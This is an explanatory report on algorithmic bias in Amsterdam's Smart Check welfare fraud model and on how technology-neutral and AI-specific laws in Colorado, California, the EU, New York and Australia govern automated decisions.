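Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on several measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
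| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was worse for Dutch applicants by one measure, because its flags were wrong more often for them, and worse for non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalise the third measure, reasoning that every group should carry an equal burden of unjustified investigations.

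This choice can leave a disparity among applicants who did nothing wrong. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data did not need investigating, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch burden to the Dutch level of 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who had done everything correctly would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for their Dutch counterparts. The difference in how many people needed investigating may itself be unreliable, because it is based on labels assigned by city staff, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

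#### Before and after the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the city reweighted the past cases the model learned from. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The model therefore learned a weaker link between needing investigation and any feature common among non-Western applicants. On the old applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In the city's tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate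 than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

The pilot, in which the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, went badly. The next table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Corrected model, old applications | Corrected model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Almost equal | Dutch |
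| Gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Men, much as before | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood | Not reported | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The city had not tested for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports found that bias, and judging by the figures for the old applications, the correction for nationality had made it worse.

Sources disagree on how well the pilot worked. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the old procedure at finding applications that needed one. The city's final evaluation, as Openresearch.amsterdam describes it, found that the model appeared to perform better and produce fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that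 they did not, in which case the pilot had no comparison group and could not establish which method was better.

Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men, a ratio of 1.22. The result would be inconclusive because the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.7 to 6.1 percentage points, so chance alone could explain it. A pilot of this size could reveal a large bias but could not rule out a moderate one.

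Part of the failure fairly clearly came from a mismatch between the training data, where more than half of the cases were labelled as needing investigation, and practice, where caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If a score of 0.56 was accurate when half the cases needed investigation, it would mean a probability of only about 9% when 7% did, assuming the groups were otherwise alike. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

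The city had some warning that a correction might not hold. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes a study that Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020, which found that formulas for making algorithms fairer do not always deliver what they promise. Such methods can still look good in research. Achterhold and colleagues found that most of the corrections they tried made a model for profiling job seekers fairer without making it less accurate. But Smart Check had also looked fair before its pilot. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that discrimination can really be established only after it has occurred. A small pilot at least limits how many people any discrimination affects.

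#### The decision to stop

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam did well by New and Castro's test. It had controls to check that the model worked as intended, it looked for harm, and it stopped using the model when it could not rule harm out. Error analysis on live cases was also useful because it contradicted the reassuring results of earlier tests.

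But the Participation Council had advised the city to stop 20 months earlier, and better figures would not have answered its objection. It estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, or roughly 48 of the 1,600 in the pilot, and considered it disproportionate to profile everyone to find them. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, warned that equal treatment by nationality would not guarantee equal treatment of, say, migrant women. He told the journalists that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and had still continued with a fundamentally bad idea. The Participation Council's advice changed which features the model used, but officials still decided whether to test it. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month when officials had planned to start the pilot.

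The outside scrutiny was unusually thorough. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this had not been done before. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, the audit uncovered the bias against parents. Outsiders rarely get this much cooperation. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to obtain similar material. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, filed public records requests with ten Dutch cities for their impact assessments and bias analyses.

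The public Algorithm Register gives a much less complete picture. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including more equal treatment of almost all groups. The entry gives no results from the pilot.

Amsterdam's caseworkers have gone back to screening every application themselves, although the city's analysis found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. The Pulitzer Center article reports that the city promised a study of human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

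## Technology-neutral rules and the laws that test them

A technology-neutral rule attaches duties to a decision or its effects, however an organisation makes the decision. Such a rule would treat Amsterdam's Smart Check and the caseworkers who took over its work alike, although the city listed Smart Check in a public register and not the caseworkers. Most recent AI laws, by contrast, apply only when software takes part in the decision, and often only to certain kinds of software.

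### What neutrality can mean

Koops argues in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that the phrase "technology-neutral" covers several aims, and that a law should be abstract enough to last but specific enough for people to know what it requires. Reed, in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), distinguishes a law that is indifferent to technology from one that regulates a technology without favouring any particular version of it. Libel law is indifferent to technology because it applies to a false statement whether it appears in a newspaper or on a website.

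A law on consequential decisions can be technology-neutral by imposing the same duties on human and machine decisions, by imposing the same duties on all kinds of software, or by letting operators choose how to comply. US credit law is neutral in all three ways. A lender must give a refused applicant its reasons whether a clerk or any kind of model made the decision, and it has some choice in how it selects those reasons. Canada's directive is neutral only between kinds of software. It does not cover decisions that officials make without automation, and it prescribes a questionnaire instead of letting operators choose how to comply.

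A law can also favour one technology without naming it. The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures named no method, but its requirements for the strongest class of signature matched public-key cryptography so closely that little else qualified. A credit law that required lenders to report how many points each factor took off an applicant's score would have a similar effect, since only additive models assign points that way.

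### The case for neutral rules

The simplest argument for technology-neutral rules is that existing law already covers most of the harm from AI. Refusing someone a loan because of her race is illegal whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, which is why New and Castro wanted regulators to enforce existing laws before legislators wrote new ones.

Rules about one technology also age quickly. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, which the legislators later dropped. They also had to add rules for general-purpose models, which hardly featured in the proposal.

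Operators can avoid rules that cover only one technology by switching methods. If a law applied only to machine learning, the lender in our example could print the model's four scores for income and missed payments on a card, have a clerk read them off, and still refuse the same people. The Dutch education agency's discriminatory profiling rules used no machine learning either.

### The case against them

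Critics of neutral rules reply that machine decisions differ in kind, because of their scale, their opacity and the absence of intent.

Scale is a weaker argument for AI-specific rules than it looks. One faulty model can cause 200 settled debts to be misread in a year, but so can one faulty instruction in a manual that every clerk follows. A neutral law could account for scale by requiring error analysis from any organisation that applies one rule to, say, more than 1,000 people a year. That would cover the model and the manual but not a landlord who chooses one tenant.

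The absence of intent is a more serious problem. Much of discrimination law requires claimants to show that someone acted because of race or sex, which they do with remarks, emails or inconsistent excuses. A model has no motives, and its builders may not have meant to discriminate. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) concluded that US employment law would miss much of the discrimination that results from data mining. Liability for discriminatory effects is meant to fill this gap, but the CFPB no longer recognises it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the Act now protects people less well against models than against clerks, even though its wording covers both equally.

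In *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013) conclude from such cases that when a technology erodes a right, lawmakers may need a rule about that technology to restore the protection people had before.

### The human standard of explanation

Opacity raises the question of how much explanation a machine decision requires. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues started from the explanations the law demands of people. It often demands none, and juries, for example, don't normally give reasons for their verdicts. The researchers found that society tends to demand an explanation when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was mistaken would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. Poor inputs, a seemingly inexplicable outcome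 or distrust of the decision-maker may raise that suspicion.

The explanation should identify the main factors in the decision, show whether changing a particular factor would have changed the outcome, or explain why similar cases had different outcomes. None of this requires the operator to reveal how the model works internally. Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that AI systems could and should, for now, meet roughly the standard that the law applies to people, though they thought a different standard might suit later systems.

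Even when the same standard applies to human and AI decisions, they require different preparation. A loan officer can try to reconstruct her reasons when someone asks, but a lender can explain a model's output only if it kept the inputs and the version of the model it used. The condition about suspicion is also a problem, because the 200 applicants with misread debts each got an ordinary refusal and may have had no grounds for suspicion until they saw the reasons.

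Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) went further in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, arguing that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Courts accept reasons that describe what a judge believed and was trying to achieve, without an account of what happened in the judge's brain. The researchers think that similar explanations should generally be enough for machines.

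Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that some situations, such as automated transport, do justify a higher standard for algorithms. After a crash, learning that a car "believed" the road was clear is of little use. An engineer needs to know which part of the system produced the error before it happens in other cars of that model.

A judge's stated reasons also bind the judge, who is expected to apply them in the next similar case, and a higher court can reverse a judgment whose reasons are bad. A language model's stated reasons do not bind it in this way, as the example of the men and women in the road showed. However, an operator can rerun a model with one fact changed, which is impossible with a judge. Where such a test takes very little effort, it seems reasonable to require it of the lender's model even though nobody could require it of a loan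 officer. This is a double standard, but it follows from a difference in how models and people can be tested.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has tried two approaches in two years. Its 2024 act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States and required developers and operators of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Operators would have had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. The law firm Lathrop GPM identifies these requirements as the main targets of business criticism.

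The 2024 act never took effect. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, and focuses on what operators must tell people.

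PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is only partly right to describe this as a shift of focus from the technology to real-world outcomes. An adverse outcome triggers most of the duties only if software influenced it, so the act does not help an applicant whom a loan officer refuses without using any software.

#### Which software the new act covers

The main definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is of automated decision-making technology, and it does not mention AI. It covers any technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to generate output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The output can be a score, a ranking, a recommendation or other information. On its own, this definition would cover both a points table from the 1970s and a language model.

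The act then narrows the definition by exempting tools such as calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls. It also exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis, provided that they do not use machine learning, foundation models or large language models, so whether the act applies can depend on the choice of software. If the lender fits an additive model to its past loans, copies the weights into a spreadsheet and has an officer read off each score, the spreadsheet only adds up numbers that machine learning produced. The wording leaves it unclear whether such a spreadsheet "uses" machine learning, and the applicant would get the same score whether or not it is exempt.

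Another exemption covers tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review, but a summary can still determine the outcome. If a language model condenses an applicant's file for a loan officer and leaves out her receipt for a settled debt, the officer will probably refuse her, and the lender could argue that the act did not apply.

The act also excludes fraud prevention from its list of consequential decisions. Amsterdam's model and the Dutch education agency's rules both selected people for checks, so similar systems in Colorado might fall outside the act regardless of the software they used.

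#### What operators must do

The operator must notify people before using a covered system, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the operator must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data the system used.

The person can then ask to correct wrong data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Our applicant could have the $900 debt corrected, but not the 0.30 itself. For that she would need a human review, which the operator must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, authority to overrule the decision and enough information to understand the system's main factors. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not defer to the output by default.

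It is hard to predict what "commercially reasonable" will mean. If a review costs the lender a tenth of the profit on a good loan, reviewing all 2,500 refusals would cost 250 units a year, or about 6% of the roughly 4,000 units it earns. The actual cost would be much lower because many applicants would never ask for a review.

The act does not expressly require the operator to give its reasons. The state's attorney general, who has to write the detailed rules, added this requirement in a first draft in August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The draft required operators to state the principal reasons specifically, disclose any score behind them and identify the data that produced the score. Under the draft, an operator that could not accurately explain those reasons would be breaking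 the law. The CFPB had taken a similar position on credit in a circular that it later withdrew.

The draft accepted a lender's federal adverse action notice as long as the lender added the information Colorado required about the system, correction and review. The reasons given to the applicant would still follow the federal standard, so "income; payment history" might be enough.

The new act therefore keeps explanations but drops impact assessments, and it doesn't require confidence measures or error analysis. Developers must disclose known limitations, but a developer that has never tested its system may not know of any. The attorney general evidently noticed this gap, because the Colorado Department of Law asked in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or state that they had done no testing.

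### Deciding whether a score influenced a decision

The act applies only if the system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a minimal ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome. Suppose a loan officer sees an applicant's score of 0.30, reads her bank statements and refuses the loan. Only the officer could know whether the score made a difference, and even the officer may not.

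The attorney general proposed two ways to settle such cases. Under the stricter one, a factor with more than a trivial effect was not minimal, even if other factors counted for more. Under the looser one, an output could be minimal if other information played a significantly larger role. Both included a presumption that the output had influenced the decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it beforehand and the decision agreed with it. The operator could then try to prove otherwise.

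Business groups objected that this test was too broad. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, said Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's. In October the attorney general chose the looser standard, which the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed. But Crenshaw (2026) wrote in the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption still treats correlation as causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software.

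This objection has some merit. If officers who never see the score would agree with the model in 85% of cases, agreement in any one case is weak evidence that the score affected the decision. But the lender can measure the effect by hiding the score in a random sample of applications. If officers agree with the model in 95% of cases when they see the score and 85% when they don't, the score probably changes about one decision in ten. Only the lender can run this test, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the lender.

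The Chamber also asked the attorney general to exclude tools that apply fixed cut-offs set by people, because such tools involve no discretion. But if a cut-off is bad, such a tool applies it to everyone. The exclusion would also let operators avoid the act by moving the same decision into a simpler program, which the act's broad definition otherwise prevents.

Consumer groups considered the draft too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups commented that operators could use several provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams made the same argument at the public hearing on 26 October. Business groups at that hearing complained of conflicts with existing laws and a short deadline, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

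*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November and kept the presumption. To rebut it, an operator needs evidence that the person who decided had enough time, expertise and authority, and independently examined substantial other information. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager sees candidates' scores but also reads their work samples and interviews them. The presumption still applies, but this manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, whereas a manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate cannot.

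The adopted rules also require an operator to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, which should prevent a lender from having one model check another, but also prevents the reviewer from using AI to find a misread document.

None of this is certain to take effect on schedule. Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final, and that a court order in xAI's case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office said it intends to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt.

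### California and the EU

California's rules on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027, but they cover far fewer systems. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that the rules cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The rules also leave out smaller businesses that handle little personal data, whereas Colorado's act has no size limit and includes non-profit organisations.

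People whom California's rules do cover get more information than people in Colorado. Before using the system, the business must tell them which categories of data affect the output, what part a person plays and how they can opt out. Some businesses can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced. Colorado requires only a general notice at the start, with details after an adverse decision.

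The difference in scope matters most when a person takes part in the decision. If the loan officer reads both the applicant's file and score, California's test treats the decision as human, while Colorado presumes that the score influenced it. The experiments with doctors support Colorado's presumption, since biased predictions made the doctors less accurate even though they had the training, the X-rays and full authority to disagree.

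The EU's AI Act regulates a narrower range of software. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate output, and its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. The Dutch education agency's profiling rules would probably fall outside the Act, though European data protection and equality law would still apply. The Act does cover systems such as credit scoring models, and a loan officer's involvement generally doesn't change that.

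| Law | Decisions by people alone | Kinds of software | A person sees the output and then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Covered | All | Covered |
| Colorado | Not covered | Any computation on personal data, with exemptions | Presumed covered if the decision matches the output |
| California | Not covered | Any computation on personal data | Not covered if the person reviews the case properly and can change the result |
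| EU AI Act | Not covered | Systems that infer how to produce their output | Usually covered |

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its prohibitions began to apply in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties on explanation (Article 86), impact assessment (Article 27) and incident reporting (Article 73) depend on a system being classed as high-risk. Until December 2027, European applicants mostly have to rely on the GDPR, which regulates automated decisions without defining AI.

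### When employers decide whether a law applies

All these scope tests leave operators to judge first whether the law covers them. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, covers hiring tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that describes the tool's output as one factor among several can therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

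Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports on employers' websites, and they found few. The researchers called this result "null compliance" because nobody outside a company could tell whether a missing report broke the law. An employer whose audit revealed a large disparity also had a reason to decide that its tool fell outside the law's definition, since publishing the figures could lead to a lawsuit.

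Official enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city agency in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because a candidate who gets no notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three quarters of their calls about such tools did not reach the right place.

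Colorado's presumption improves on this because an operator that claims an exemption for human judgement must prove it, though only once somebody asks. An operator that thinks the act doesn't apply won't send disclosures, so its applicants won't know to complain. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and for most first violations must give the operator 60 days to correct the problem. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee.

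The AI Act handles one version of this problem better. If a developer considers its system exempt even though it belongs to a high-risk category, the developer must document its reasons before selling the system, so an authority can at least check them.

US credit law avoids the problem because its duty to give reasons does not depend on the technology. An applicant who is refused without reasons, or without notice of her right to ask for them, can tell that something is wrong, whether a person or a machine made the decision. This may be the best practical argument for neutrality. Because the duty applies to every refusal, the lender cannot avoid it by disputing how much its officer relied on a score.

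### Relying on general law in Australia

Australia relies more on general law to govern AI than most countries do. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings, but in its *National AI Plan* of December 2025 it chose to build on existing laws, which it describes as largely technology-neutral.

Australia had already tested general law on an automated system. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared welfare recipients' records with tax office figures for their annual income, which it divided evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the government assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, concluded that she had hidden earnings while on benefits, and required her to prove that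 she owed nothing.

A law limited to machine learning would not have applied, because the calculation was simple division. Ordinary social security law did apply, and it gave the government no basis for claiming debts on averaged income alone. But the government conceded this only in November 2019, after a recipient took it to court. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021.

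General law therefore covered the harm without defining AI, as supporters of technology-neutral rules would expect. But the law worked very slowly, because each recipient received a separate demand and few had the means to challenge it. A duty to check a sample of debts against payslips could have exposed the error within months.

Australia has since added a specific disclosure duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially helps to make. The duty covers any computer program, including one that only does simple arithmetic.
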